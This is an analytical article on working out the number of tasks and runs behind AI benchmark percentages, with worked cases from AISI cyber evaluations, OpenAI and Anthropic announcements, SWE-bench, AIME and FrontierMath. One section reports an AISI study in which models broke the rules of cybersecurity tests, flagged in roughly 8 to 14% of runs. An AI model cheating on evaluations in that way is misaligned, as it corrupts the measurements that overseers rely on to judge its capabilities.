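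Cox's command looks for the smallest total that fits the reported percentages. For benchmark scores, keeping every total that fits is better, because the smallest can be wrong.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that four models passed 53.33%, 80%, 73.33% and 93.33% of a set of simulated hacking scenarios. The smallest total that fits all four percentages is 15, with 8, 12, 11 and 14 passes, and the only other totals below 800 that fit are multiples of 15. The card lists 15 scenarios by name, which matches the smallest total.

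The search is for the number of graded results in the average, which equals the number of attempts only if the evaluator graded and averaged every attempt separately. OpenAI gave each model 16 trials on each of 15 scenarios, or 240 trials in all, but counted a scenario as passed if at least one trial succeeded. Each percentage is therefore an average of 15 results, and 240 fits only because it is a multiple of 15.

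### Why several scores are better than one

About half of all totals from 1 to 1,000 fit a single percentage reported to one decimal place. Each further figure rules out most of the remaining small totals, because a wrong total N fits it with a probability of only N/1000. A wrong total of 100 fits one figure 10% of the time but fits four figures only 0.01% of the time. Large totals are much harder to rule out. A wrong total of 900 fits four figures 66% of the time, and about 200 of the totals from 1 to 1,000 would fit four unrelated figures.

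All of this assumes that the figures share one total. The vendor shares do, because they divide a single group of people. Different models' scores share a total only if the evaluator gave every model the same tasks and number of runs, and a chart can mix run counts without making it obvious. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a chart of results on easier tasks averages ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for GPT-5 and later models.

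If a reader searched for one total that fits a row mixing five-run and ten-run models, the result would normally be the ten-run total. A score from five runs also fits ten runs of the same tasks, because doubling both the successes and the attempts leaves the percentage unchanged. The reader would then conclude that the newer models, which had five runs, had twice as many attempts as they did. If the task counts also differ, for instance 477 for one model and 500 for another, the search may return a total that matches neither model's actual total.

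Scores of 0% and 100% fit every total, so GPT-5.5's 100% on AISI's easier tasks doesn't help find the total. A failure rate rules out the same totals as the matching success rate, so using both doesn't narrow the search further, and neither does using the same percentage twice.

### AISI's expert-level tasks

In spring 2026 AISI published results on short hacking exercises sorted into four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates at the hardest level, expert: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It gives the size of the whole suite, 95 tasks, but not the number of expert tasks or attempts.

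The easiest percentage to start with is 71.4%, because 5/7 (71.43%) rounds to it, so every multiple of 7 is a possible total. Any other fraction with denominator N differs from 5/7 by at least 100/(7N) percentage points, and the interval that rounds to 71.4% extends only 0.0786 points below 5/7 and 0.0214 points above it. A different fraction can therefore fall inside the interval only if N is at least 182, so a total below 182 must be one of the 25 multiples of 7 in that range.

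Only five of these 25 totals are consistent with Mythos Preview's 68.6%, and only one of those five is also consistent with GPT-5.4's 52.4%. The table shows how many successes each of the five would require.

| Total attempts | 71.4% | 68.6% | 52.4% | 48.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 25 | 24 | None | 17 |
| 70 | 50 | 48 | None | 34 |
| **105** | **75** | **72** | **55** | **51** |
| 140 | 100 | 96 | None | 68 |
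| 175 | 125 | 120 | None | 85 |

So 105 is the only common total below 182. The next three are 185, 210 and 290.

The search doesn't show how the 105 attempts were divided between tasks and runs. They could be 15 tasks with seven runs each, 21 with five, 35 with three, or 105 with one. A percentage depends only on the number of successes and the total, so the search can identify the product n × r, but finding n and r individually takes other evidence.

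According to the chart captions in AISI's post on Mythos Preview, each model's score on the two harder levels is an average over five runs. If AISI used the same design for GPT-5.5, the 105 attempts were five runs on each of 21 expert tasks. They can't have been single runs on 105 tasks, because the whole suite had only 95.

With five runs per task, the task counts below 95 that fit all four scores are 21, 37, 42, 58, 63, 74, 79 and 84. OpenAI's system card also reports AISI's results as *pass@5*, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five attempts. This measure counts each task once, so the total is the number of tasks. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 has a pass@5 of 90.5% and GPT-5.4 has one of 71.4%. The only task counts below 95 that fit both percentages are 21 (with 19 and 15 tasks solved), 42, 63 and 84.

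The margins of error decide between these four. OpenAI prints them as ±12.9 points for GPT-5.5 and ±19.8 for GPT-5.4. A common formula for a 95% margin, where p is the share of tasks solved, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/(n − 1))

With 21 tasks, the calculated margins are 12.9 and 19.8 points, exactly as printed. With 42 tasks they are 9.0 and 13.8, and with 63 or 84 they would be even smaller.

AISI's later post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports the same conclusion. It describes a suite of 96 tasks and breaks down a subset of 70, of which 8 are at expert level. Even if the other 26 were all at expert level, the suite would have only 34 expert tasks. If the spring suite differed from this one by a single task, it could not have had 37 or more expert tasks, and 35 with three runs is very unlikely. The task count of 21 is still an inference, but it agrees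 with everything that AISI and OpenAI have published about the design.

Scores for the same model can differ between reports, so it would be a mistake to combine them in one row. AISI's first post reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, which would be 77 successes out of 105 instead of 72. OpenAI's card gives GPT-5.5 an average of 66.7% on expert tasks, or 70 successes instead of 75. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while Digital Watch reports two of ten. AISI evidently repeated or extended some of its tests between these reports. If the total stayed the same throughout, the 66.7% rules out 185 and 290 attempts. Inferring the total from the four figures that Digital Watch reports together does not require this extra assumption.

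### How often a total fits by accident

If m percentages are unrelated to a total N, the probability that they all fit N by chance is about (N/1000)^m. For four percentages and a total of 105, this is 0.105⁴, or about 1 in 8,200.

That is the right calculation for a total that the reader had in mind beforehand, such as the published size of a benchmark. A search tries many totals, and each has its own chance of fitting. Adding up the probabilities for every total from 1 to N gives the expected number of accidental fits up to that point, which is roughly

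N/(m + 1) × (N/1000)^m

For 105 attempts and four percentages, the factor N/(m + 1) is 21, so the expected number of accidental fits is 0.0026. Four arbitrary percentages would therefore fit a common total of 105 or less about once in 400 tries.

The same formula shows when a search is worth doing. The table gives the expected number of totals smaller than the true one that fit by chance.

| True total | 1 figure | 2 figures | 4 figures | 10 figures |
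|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.009 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 105 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | Below 0.001 |
| 300 | 45 | 9 | 0.5 | Below 0.001 |
| 475 | 113 | 36 | 4.8 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 125 | 42 | 6.2 | 0.04 |

Two or three scores are usually enough to find the total for a mathematics test with 30 attempts. For one run of SWE-bench Verified, with 500 attempts, even four scores would leave about six smaller totals that fit by chance, and a reader would want ten scores.

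These probabilities assume that the figures are independent, meaning that whether one fits a total doesn't change the chance that the others do. AISI's four scores break this assumption. Mythos Preview's 68.6% and Opus 4.7's 48.6% differ by exactly 20 points, and 20% of any multiple of five is a whole number. So if the total is a multiple of five, either both scores fit it or neither does. GPT-5.5's 71.4% fits whenever those two do, because 71.4 and 68.6 add up to exactly 140, and 140% of a multiple of five is also a whole number.

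For any design with five runs, the four scores therefore provide only two separate tests, GPT-5.4's 52.4% and any one of the others. Given the ties, 105 attempts would fit by chance about 1% of the time (0.105²). The expected number of chance fits among all multiples of five up to 105 would be 0.08 instead of 0.0026. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since such ties are more common when the true total is small and fewer scores are possible. Still, the four percentages alone are weaker evidence for 105 than the standard formula suggests, and much of the support for that total comes from the pass@5 results and their margins.

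Before relying on the formula, a reader can look for such ties by checking whether any two scores sum to or differ by a round number such as 10, 20 or 50.

### Why the smaller total is usually the better guess

If a total fits the reported percentages, so does every multiple of it. For example, 75 out of 105 rounds to 71.4%, and so does 150 out of 210, because it is the same fraction. As long as 105 fits, no number of further scores from the same test can rule out 210, 315 or 420.

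The percentages can make these totals improbable, though. If AISI had made 210 attempts per model, the four success counts would be 150, 144, 110 and 102, all even. An even count is about as likely as an odd one, so four even counts would occur only about one time in 16. A total of 105 attempts requires no such coincidence. In general, m scores favour a total over its double by about 2^m to 1.

The same reasoning works for totals that are not multiples of each other. A total of N allows N + 1 different scores. If each is equally likely, the probability of obtaining a particular set of m scores is 1/(N + 1)^m. The ratio of these probabilities for two totals, called a *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the scores favour one total over the other. With four scores, the ratio for 105 attempts against 185 is (186/106)⁴, or about 9.5 to 1.

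For percentages reported to one decimal place, the ratio stops growing once the larger total reaches about 1,000, because only 1,001 different percentages are possible. The argument from the even last digits of Willison's ten SWE-bench scores was a comparison of this kind.

Psychologists who study concept learning call this preference the *size principle*. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a standard illustration, Tenenbaum's "number game", in which the player has to work out the rule an unknown computer program uses to generate numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose it produces 20, 50, 70 and 90. The rule could be "even numbers" or "multiples of ten". The range contains 50 even numbers but only ten multiples of ten, so each draw had a probability of 1/50 under the first rule and 1/10 under the second. The four draws together are therefore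 5⁴, or 625, times as likely under the narrower rule.

This works only if the program chooses its numbers at random from those the rule allows and the draws are independent. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) explains that smaller hypotheses get more weight because sampling is random, and that the probability of one draw is raised to the power of the number of draws because the draws are independent.

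For benchmark scores, the counterpart of random sampling is the assumption that all attainable scores are equally likely. A strong model is in fact much more likely to score 70% than 3%, but such a broad preference hardly matters. If the plausible scores lie between 40% and 80%, a total of 210 still has about twice as many of them as a total of 105, so the ratio for each reported percentage remains close to 2.

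A bigger problem is that some success counts are more likely than others, because models tend to solve the same tasks in every run. If a model solved 15 of 21 tasks in all five runs and never solved the other six, it would have 75 successes out of 105, and its score would also fit a total of 21. Success counts are therefore multiples of the run count more often than chance would predict, and a search may return the task count instead of the total. In AISI's results, GPT-5.5's 71.4% and GPT-5.4's 52.4% both fit 21 attempts, with 15 and 11 successes, so a reader who had only these two OpenAI scores would have found 21 as the smallest common total. The scores of the two Anthropic models rule out 21.

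The likelihood ratio also leaves out anything the reader already knows about the totals. If AISI had stated that it ran ten attempts per task, a ratio of 16 to 1 against 210 would be no reason to doubt that statement, because one-in-16 coincidences are common and a published description of the design is better evidence.

### Searching for a total that AISI published

AISI's study of models that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests can be used to test the search against a known total. The Decoder reports a total of 475 runs for GPT-5.4, and the shares of runs that AISI flagged for rule-breaking are consistent with that total for all five models. Because the total comes from AISI and not from a search, the 5% probability of an accidental match (0.475⁴) needs no correction for the number of totals tried.

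Now suppose that AISI had published only the five percentages. By the formula for searches, about two totals below 475 should fit them by accident. There is in fact one, 396:

| Share of runs flagged | Flagged runs if the total is 475 | Flagged runs if the total is 396 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 67 | 56 |
| 12.6% | 60 | 50 |
| 11.4% | 54 | 45 |
| 9.1% | 43 | 36 |
| 7.8% | 37 | 31 |

A reader who took the smallest common total would have wrongly reported 396 runs per model, and the likelihood ratio would have favored that total by about 2.5 to 1. All five percentages fit 396 perfectly, so the reader couldn't have detected the error from them. The same procedure gives a well-supported answer for AISI's expert tasks because their total is much smaller.

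A reader who knew that AISI usually makes five attempts per task would have avoided the error by considering only multiples of five. The smallest multiple that fits the percentages is 475. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* confirms this total, reporting 475 runs for each of the five models. AISI may have run 95 tasks five times each, since the suite it used in the spring had 95 tasks, but 475 runs could also be 25 tasks with 19 runs each.

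## Detecting repeated runs and estimating their number

When the task count n is known, the total number of attempts, N = n × r, depends only on the run count r. N must be a multiple of n, which makes the search for a common total much shorter. On a 30-task test, the reader tries totals of 30, 60, 90 and so on, and keeps every run count that fits all the scores.

The smallest run count that fits the scores is only a lower bound. Its multiples also fit, and for percentages with one decimal, so does any run count that brings the total to 1,000 attempts or more. The size of the benchmark therefore limits how many runs can be inferred from the scores.

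| Benchmark | Tasks | Run count from which every score fits |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (mathematics competitions) | 30 | 34 |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 50 | 20 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 198 | 6 |
| Aider polyglot (code editing) | 225 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 2 |

One-decimal scores can show that a SWE-bench Verified result came from more than one run, but not how many. On a 30-problem mathematics test, they can show that there were dozens of runs.

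The scores that are most informative about the number of runs are close to, but not equal to, a score that a single run could produce. In its GPT-5 announcement for developers, OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 mini at 40.2% on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. An average of 12 correct answers per run would give exactly 40%, however many runs there were. The model must therefore have given at least one more correct answer in total, and that answer must have added less than 0.25 percentage points, because the exact score is below 40.25%. One answer adds that little only if there are more than 400 attempts, so there were at least 14 runs (169 out of 420 is 40.24%). By contrast, GPT-5 mini's 91.1% is about a third of the way between the scores for 27 and 28 correct answers, and three runs are enough to produce it (82 out of 90).

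### Checking the method against published run counts

Vals AI's *AIME Benchmark* is a convenient check because it states its design. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, for 480 attempts per model. It reports 86.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 74.0% for DeepSeek R1.

The smallest run count that fits the score of 86.5% is eight, with 415 successes out of 480. DeepSeek R1's 74.0% also fits eight runs (355 successes), but it already fits five (222 out of 300), so a reader with only that score would have guessed too low. The two scores together give the right answer, but with some luck. Two scores from eight runs would single out eight only about half the time, mainly because both success counts are even in a quarter of cases, and four runs then fit as well.

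*MathArena* (2025) allows a larger test. It evaluates models on new mathematics competitions, and its main results cover 15 models on four of them: AIME, HMMT and BRUMO, with 30 problems each, and SMT, with 53. Every model answered each problem four times, so the totals should be 120 attempts for each of the first three competitions and 212 for SMT. All 60 scores fit these totals. Four is also the smallest run count that fits the scores for each competition, and a single score from each rules out one, two and three runs: 89.2% on AIME, 77.5% on HMMT, 95.8% on BRUMO and 78.8% on SMT.

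*MathArena* could mislead a reader who skips the arithmetic, because it describes each model as evaluated "once per competition" before mentioning the four responses per question. The first statement alone implies 30 attempts on AIME, which would make most of the scores impossible.

### One run of Aider polyglot

The 29-row table in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement gives no run counts. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, gives the task count for SWE-bench Verified but no run counts, so those for the table can only be inferred from the scores. OpenAI does disclose run counts in some other documents, such as the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports 16 trials per hacking scenario.

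Aider polyglot is the simplest case. The public benchmark has 225 exercises, and all eight of OpenAI's scores fit one run:

| Model | Score | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 198 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.6% | 161 |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.4% | 109 |
| o3 | 79.6% | 179 |
| o4-mini | 58.2% | 131 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.9% | 119 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.6% | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6.2% | 14 |

Eight unrelated scores would all fit 225 attempts by chance about 7 times in a million (0.225⁸). OpenAI does not give the number of exercises, but the scores support 225, since no smaller total fits all eight. Two runs of 225 exercises would also fit, but all eight success counts out of 450 would then have to be even, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 256.

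The counts also let us check OpenAI's claim in the text that GPT-5's error rate is one-third lower than o3's. By these counts, o3 failed 46 exercises and GPT-5 failed 27, a reduction of 41%. OpenAI may have been rounding loosely or comparing with a different o3 score.

### Six runs of HMMT, or a mixture

HMMT takes place in February and November. OpenAI published its table in August 2025, so it must have used the February problems. *MathArena* counts 30 of these, and AIME 2025 also has 30 problems. The next table gives the smallest run count that could produce each score on its own, and its last row gives the smallest run count that fits every score in the column.

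| Model | HMMT 2025 | Least runs | AIME 2025 | Least runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 1 | 94.6% | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.8% | 3 | 91.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 75.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 7 |
| o3 | 81.7% | 2 | 88.9% | 3 |
| o4-mini | 85.0% | 2 | 92.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 46.4% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.0% | 2 | 40.2% | 14 |
| **All seven** | | **6** | | **27** |

If OpenAI ran every model equally often on HMMT, the smallest possible number of runs per model is six. With six runs, the models, from top to bottom, would have succeeded on 168, 158, 136, 147, 153, 52 and 63 of 180 attempts.

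Each of these numbers is divisible by 2 or 3. With six runs per model, about two-thirds of all possible success counts are divisible by 2 or 3, so the chance that all seven would be is (2/3)⁷, or 6%. The pattern would be guaranteed if OpenAI had run some models twice and the others three times. In that case, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 would have had three runs, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini would have had two, and GPT-5 could have had either.

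These seven scores are about 8 times as probable if each model had an even chance of two or three runs as they are if every model had six. That ratio has to be weighed against how odd it would be to give different models different numbers of runs. The split doesn't follow the models' generation or size, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would fall on different sides. OpenAI also didn't take the o3 and o4-mini scores from *MathArena*, which lists 77.5% and 82.5%, while OpenAI reports 81.7% and 85.0%.

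Another row of OpenAI's table makes a mixture easier to believe. OpenAI lists eight scores on the hard version of an internal test of instruction following, whose size it does not publish. Seven of them fit a total of 114:

| Model | Score | Successes out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.0% | 73 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.8% | 75 |
| GPT-5 nano | 56.1% | 64 |
| o3 | 47.4% | 54 |
| o4-mini | 44.7% | 51 |
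| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.1% | None |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 31.6% | 36 |

Seven of the eight scores would match such a small total by accident in fewer than one in 10,000 searches, even if each search could leave out any one score. The exception, GPT-4.1 mini's 45.1%, fits 51 successes out of 113, as if one result were missing, and also fits an average of five runs (257 out of 570). Five runs for every model would fit the whole row, but the other seven success counts would then all have to be multiples of five, which has a 1 in 78,125 chance. Unless 45.1% is a typo, OpenAI used different totals in this row, and it could have done the same for HMMT.

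Without further assumptions, the HMMT scores give only a lower bound on the number of runs for each model, which is three for GPT-5 mini and two for o3. An estimate of six runs per model is correct only if all the models had the same number.

### Many runs of AIME

On AIME 2025, no shared run count below 27 fits all seven scores. With 27 runs, or 810 attempts, GPT-5 would have had 766 successes and GPT-4.1 mini 326. Run counts of 28, 30 and 32 also fit, as does every count from 33 up, so we can't tell from the scores whether there were 30 runs or 64. OpenAI seems more likely to have chosen 30 or 32 runs than 27, but that is a guess about its habits.

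If the models had different run counts, some of the scores can be explained by fewer runs. Eight runs are enough for GPT-5's 94.6% (227 correct answers out of 240), and three are enough for o3's 88.9%. But OpenAI must still have repeated AIME at least 14 times for one of its weakest models.

OpenAI almost certainly did not treat HMMT the same way. If it had averaged 30 or more runs there too, all seven scores would match a total of 180 by chance only about six times in a million. Both competitions have 30 problems, but one more correct answer moves an HMMT score averaged over six runs by 0.56 points, compared with 0.12 points for an AIME score averaged over 27 runs. A small gap between two models on HMMT is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap on AIME.

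### Customer service and science questions

OpenAI's τ²-bench airline scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are probably copied whole percentages, which leaves six scores worth testing: 62.6%, 60.0%, 41.0%, 64.8%, 60.2% and 14.0%. GPT-5's 62.6% requires at least seven runs, and o4-mini's 60.2% requires at least nine. The smallest run count that fits all six scores is ten.

Ten runs on 50 tasks make 500 attempts, so the last-digit rule for SWE-bench Verified also applies here. All six scores end in an even tenth, as the rule requires. Six arbitrary scores would fit some run count from one to ten about 3% of the time. The next run count that fits is 18 (or 16, if OpenAI's software rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit), and the likelihood ratio favours ten over 18 by about 34 to 1.

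OpenAI's retail and telecom scores on τ²-bench are also compatible with ten runs per task. Excluding the scores OpenAI probably copied, the smallest run count that fits all the scores in a domain is eight for both the 115 retail tasks and the 114 telecom tasks, and every higher count also fits. If OpenAI used one design for all three domains, the count is ten, because the airline scores rule out eight and nine. GPT-5's airline score of 62.6% is impossible with the four runs per task that Barres and colleagues used.

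GPQA Diamond gives much weaker evidence. On 198 questions, GPT-5's 85.7% requires at least three runs (509 correct out of 594) and o4-mini's 81.4% requires at least four (645 out of 792). Four runs fit all eight scores in the row, but they would also fit eight arbitrary scores about 15% of the time. Five runs cannot produce GPT-4.1 mini's 65.0%, because 643 correct out of 990 rounds to 64.9% and 644 rounds to 65.1%. Six or more runs can produce any percentage given to one decimal place. If OpenAI treated all the models alike, it therefore averaged at least four runs, but the exact number cannot be determined from the table.

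### Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic reports its SWE-bench Verified scores on all 500 tasks, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. *Introducing Claude 4* reports 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, and *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports 74.5% for that model. None of these scores is a multiple of 0.2%, so each must be an average of at least two runs, though neither announcement gives the number of runs.

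Other scores in the Claude 4 announcement also suggest repeated runs. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 74.9% and 70.0% on GPQA Diamond, and each figure requires at least three runs. They scored 33.9% and 33.1% on AIME. If Anthropic used the 30 problems of one year, the smallest run count that fits both scores is 12, with 122 and 119 successes out of 360.

Later announcements disclose more run counts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports ten trials for SWE-bench Verified, four runs for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld and five for a multilingual knowledge test, but gives no number for AIME or τ²-bench. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* states that all its evaluations used five independent trials, and ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives the resulting SWE-bench score as 80.9%. Anthropic's product page *Claude 4.5 Haiku* gives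 only the score, 73.3%, but TechBriefly's *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5 model* (2025) reports that it is an average of 50 trials.

Most of the 2026 scores are available second-hand. Steel.dev's leaderboard collects them from Anthropic's system cards and other announcements, and includes trial counts for the three newest models. A page of notes titled *SWE-bench* lists five trials for Mythos Preview, and Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists 25 for Opus 4.6.

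| Model | Score | Possible in one run of 500? | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | No | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | No | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | No | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Yes | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | No | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | No | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Yes | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | Yes | Not in the leaderboard |
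| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | No | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Yes | Not in the leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Yes | Not in the leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | Yes | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | No | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Yes | 5 |

Half of the 14 scores end in an odd digit, as we would expect if Anthropic always averages multiple runs. The even scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are therefore poor evidence that those models had only one run. Anthropic may well give the trial counts in those models' system cards.

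Steel.dev's leaderboard also lists 15 models from other companies, and their scores show a different pattern from Anthropic's. Fourteen of the 15 end in an even tenth, and the exception is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 70.7%. If all 15 scores were averages over many runs, 14 or more would end in an even tenth only about once in 2,000 cases. Five of the scores end in zero and might be whole percentages with an added decimal, but nine of the other ten are still even. Most of these scores probably come from single runs, so comparing them with Anthropic's means comparing one attempt per task with an average of several.

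### Averages that look like single runs

Anthropic reported Sonnet 4.5's score of 77.2% as an average over ten trials, or 5,000 attempts. Any total from 3,858 to 3,862 successes rounds to that percentage, but so does a single run with 386 successes on 500 tasks. Eight models in the table have a known trial count, which is at least five for each, and four of them have a score that one run could have produced.

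A second decimal makes such averages much easier to recognise. A single run on 500 tasks always gives an even tenth followed by a zero, as in 77.20%. An average of five runs gives such a score about one time in five, and an average of ten runs about one time in ten. Two decimals also raise the lower bound on the number of runs. Keenable lists a score of 81.42% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic obtained with a modified prompt. On 500 tasks, that score requires at least nine runs, or eight if the software rounds exact halves to the nearest even digit. The reported 25 trials are consistent with this score, but 20 or more runs can produce any two-decimal score.

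A reported margin of error can also indicate the number of runs. Steel.dev gives Vals AI's own measurement of Claude Opus 5 as 97.00%, plus or minus 0.76 points. The standard error of a percentage, a measure of its uncertainty, is 100 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score as a fraction and N is the number of attempts. With p = 0.97, one run of 500 attempts gives 0.76, matching the reported margin, while five runs treated as 2,500 independent attempts would give 0.34. The margin and the two decimals both suggest a single run.

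The margin alone would be weaker evidence, because evaluators don't all use the same number in the formula. *MathArena* sets N to the number of questions, although every model answered each question four times. Working backward from such a margin gives the task count, so a reader could mistake a four-run average for a single run.

### Majority voting

Some developers have a model answer each problem many times and grade only the most common answer. This method, called *majority voting*, usually raises the score because a model's wrong answers tend to be more scattered than its correct ones. Each problem still produces one graded result, so the possible scores are the same as for a single run.

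Suppose a model answers 30 problems eight times each. On 24 problems it is right six times out of eight, and on the other six it is right once and gives some wrong answer more often. Averaging all 240 answers gives 150 correct, or 62.5%, which is impossible for one run on 30 tasks. Majority voting gives 24 correct problems out of 30, or 80.0%, which a single run could also produce.

Any procedure that selects one answer per task has the same effect. For its "high compute" scores, Anthropic has the model write several solutions to each SWE-bench task, discards those that break existing tests and uses a separate scoring model to choose among the rest. With this method, Anthropic reports 79.4% for Opus 4, 80.2% for Sonnet 4 and 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which correspond to 397, 401 and 410 solved tasks. All three scores end in an even digit, as they must when one solution per task is counted. Without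 this selection, the scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both end in an odd digit. The high-compute scores could also have ended in odd digits if Anthropic had repeated the whole selection procedure and averaged the results.

The same arithmetic also rules out some explanations for a misfit. GPT-5's 94.6% on AIME 2025 cannot come from a single majority vote on each of the 30 problems, since the nearest possible scores would be 93.3% and 96.7%. *MathArena* states that it used no majority voting, which rules out that explanation for its own scores.

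GPT-5 pro is an example of how little a fit can establish in such cases. OpenAI describes it as a version of GPT-5 that uses parallel computation while answering, and reports a score of 88.4% on GPQA. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, that score fits one graded answer per question, with 175 correct. But an arbitrary score would fit about 20% of the time, so the figure could also be an average of many runs. Even if OpenAI graded only one answer per question, we can't tell from the score how many answers the model tried before choosing one.

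## Detecting excluded tasks

A reader can look for tasks that an evaluator left out by starting at the benchmark's published size, counting down, and keeping every task count that fits all the scores. This method works well for a single run of a small benchmark, but it can fail when the scores are averaged over several runs.

### The 41 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for that model. Missing one of 43 problems would give a score of 97.7% (42/43 is 97.67%), not 97.6%. The only task counts up to 43 that can give 97.6% are 42, with 41 problems solved (97.62%), and 41, with 40 solved (97.56%).

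Scores for other models show which of the two is right. Some are in OpenAI's announcement, and more are in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that takes nearly all its scores from Epoch AI's data file.

| Model | Score | Solved out of 43 | Solved out of 42 | Solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | None | 41 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | None | None | 36 |
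| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.5% | None | None | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.0% | None | None | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | None | None | 30 |

The two missing problems are the ones Epoch AI has published out of the 43. Epoch AI states on its page that its scores cover only the private problems unless it says otherwise. LLM Reference also labels the scores as results on the private set. Of the 24 scores for the current version among LLM Reference's top 25 entries, 22 are consistent with a total of 41 problems.

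The two exceptions are Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0% and GPT-6 Sol at 90.0%. These scores match 38 and 36 solved out of 40 problems, while the nearest possible scores out of 41 are 95.1% (39 solved) and 90.2% (37 solved). Epoch AI started both runs on 22 September 2026. It started GPT-6 Luna's run the same day and Claude Sonnet 5.5's a week later, and their scores of 56.1% and 80.5% fit 41 problems but not 40, so Epoch AI had not simply dropped a problem from the benchmark.

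Perhaps a technical fault left one problem ungraded in each of the two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for the previous version, says that since November 2025 a run can count even if 2% of its problems fail to complete. But one problem in 41 is 2.4%, so Epoch AI would have had to apply the limit loosely. Alternatively, someone may have rounded 95.1% and 90.2% to whole percentages and then written them as 95.0% and 90.0%. The data file could settle this because it has more decimals; LLM Reference quotes one of its values as 0.17073, which is 7/41. A value of 0.95 for Opus 5.5 would mean that Epoch AI graded 40 problems, and 0.95122 would mean 41.

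OpenAI's own table contains another odd figure, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Solving 34 of 41 problems would give 82.9%, and no task count below 47 gives 83.0% in a single run. Averaging repeated runs of the 41 problems would take at least 20 runs to give 83.0%. OpenAI more likely started from a whole percentage, 83%, and added a zero, as it seems to have done with some τ²-bench scores. If Epoch AI ran the evaluation, its data file is a safer source than a developer's table.

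### An old score in a new table

LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6%, just above Kimi K3 at 39.0%. Kimi K3's score is 16 out of 41, but no whole number of problems out of 41, 42 or 43 gives 39.6%. GPT-5.5 Pro's score does fit 19 out of the 48 private problems in the old version of Tier 4, which also had two public problems. GPT-5.5 Pro's entry is dated 24 April 2026, before Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June. The entry's date also rules out an average of four runs on the 41 problems, which could otherwise give 39.6% (65 out of 164).

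Epoch AI's reports on earlier models confirm that it scored the old version out of 48 problems. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5.2 Pro's result as a fraction, 15/48. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives only percentages for GPT-5.4 Pro: 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI can access, 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds from it, and 38% overall. The first two percentages correspond to 7 and 11 problems, which add up to 18 out of 48, or 37.5%, and this rounds to 38%.

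Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4 and corrected 12 others, so scores from the two versions can't be ranked reliably against each other. If GPT-5.5 Pro had solved all seven removed problems, it would keep 12 of its 19 successes and score 12 out of 41, or 29.3%. If it had solved none of them, it would keep all 19 and score 46.3%. The corrections could raise or lower the score further, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.5 Pro ranks above or below Kimi K3.

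### Failures that leave no trace

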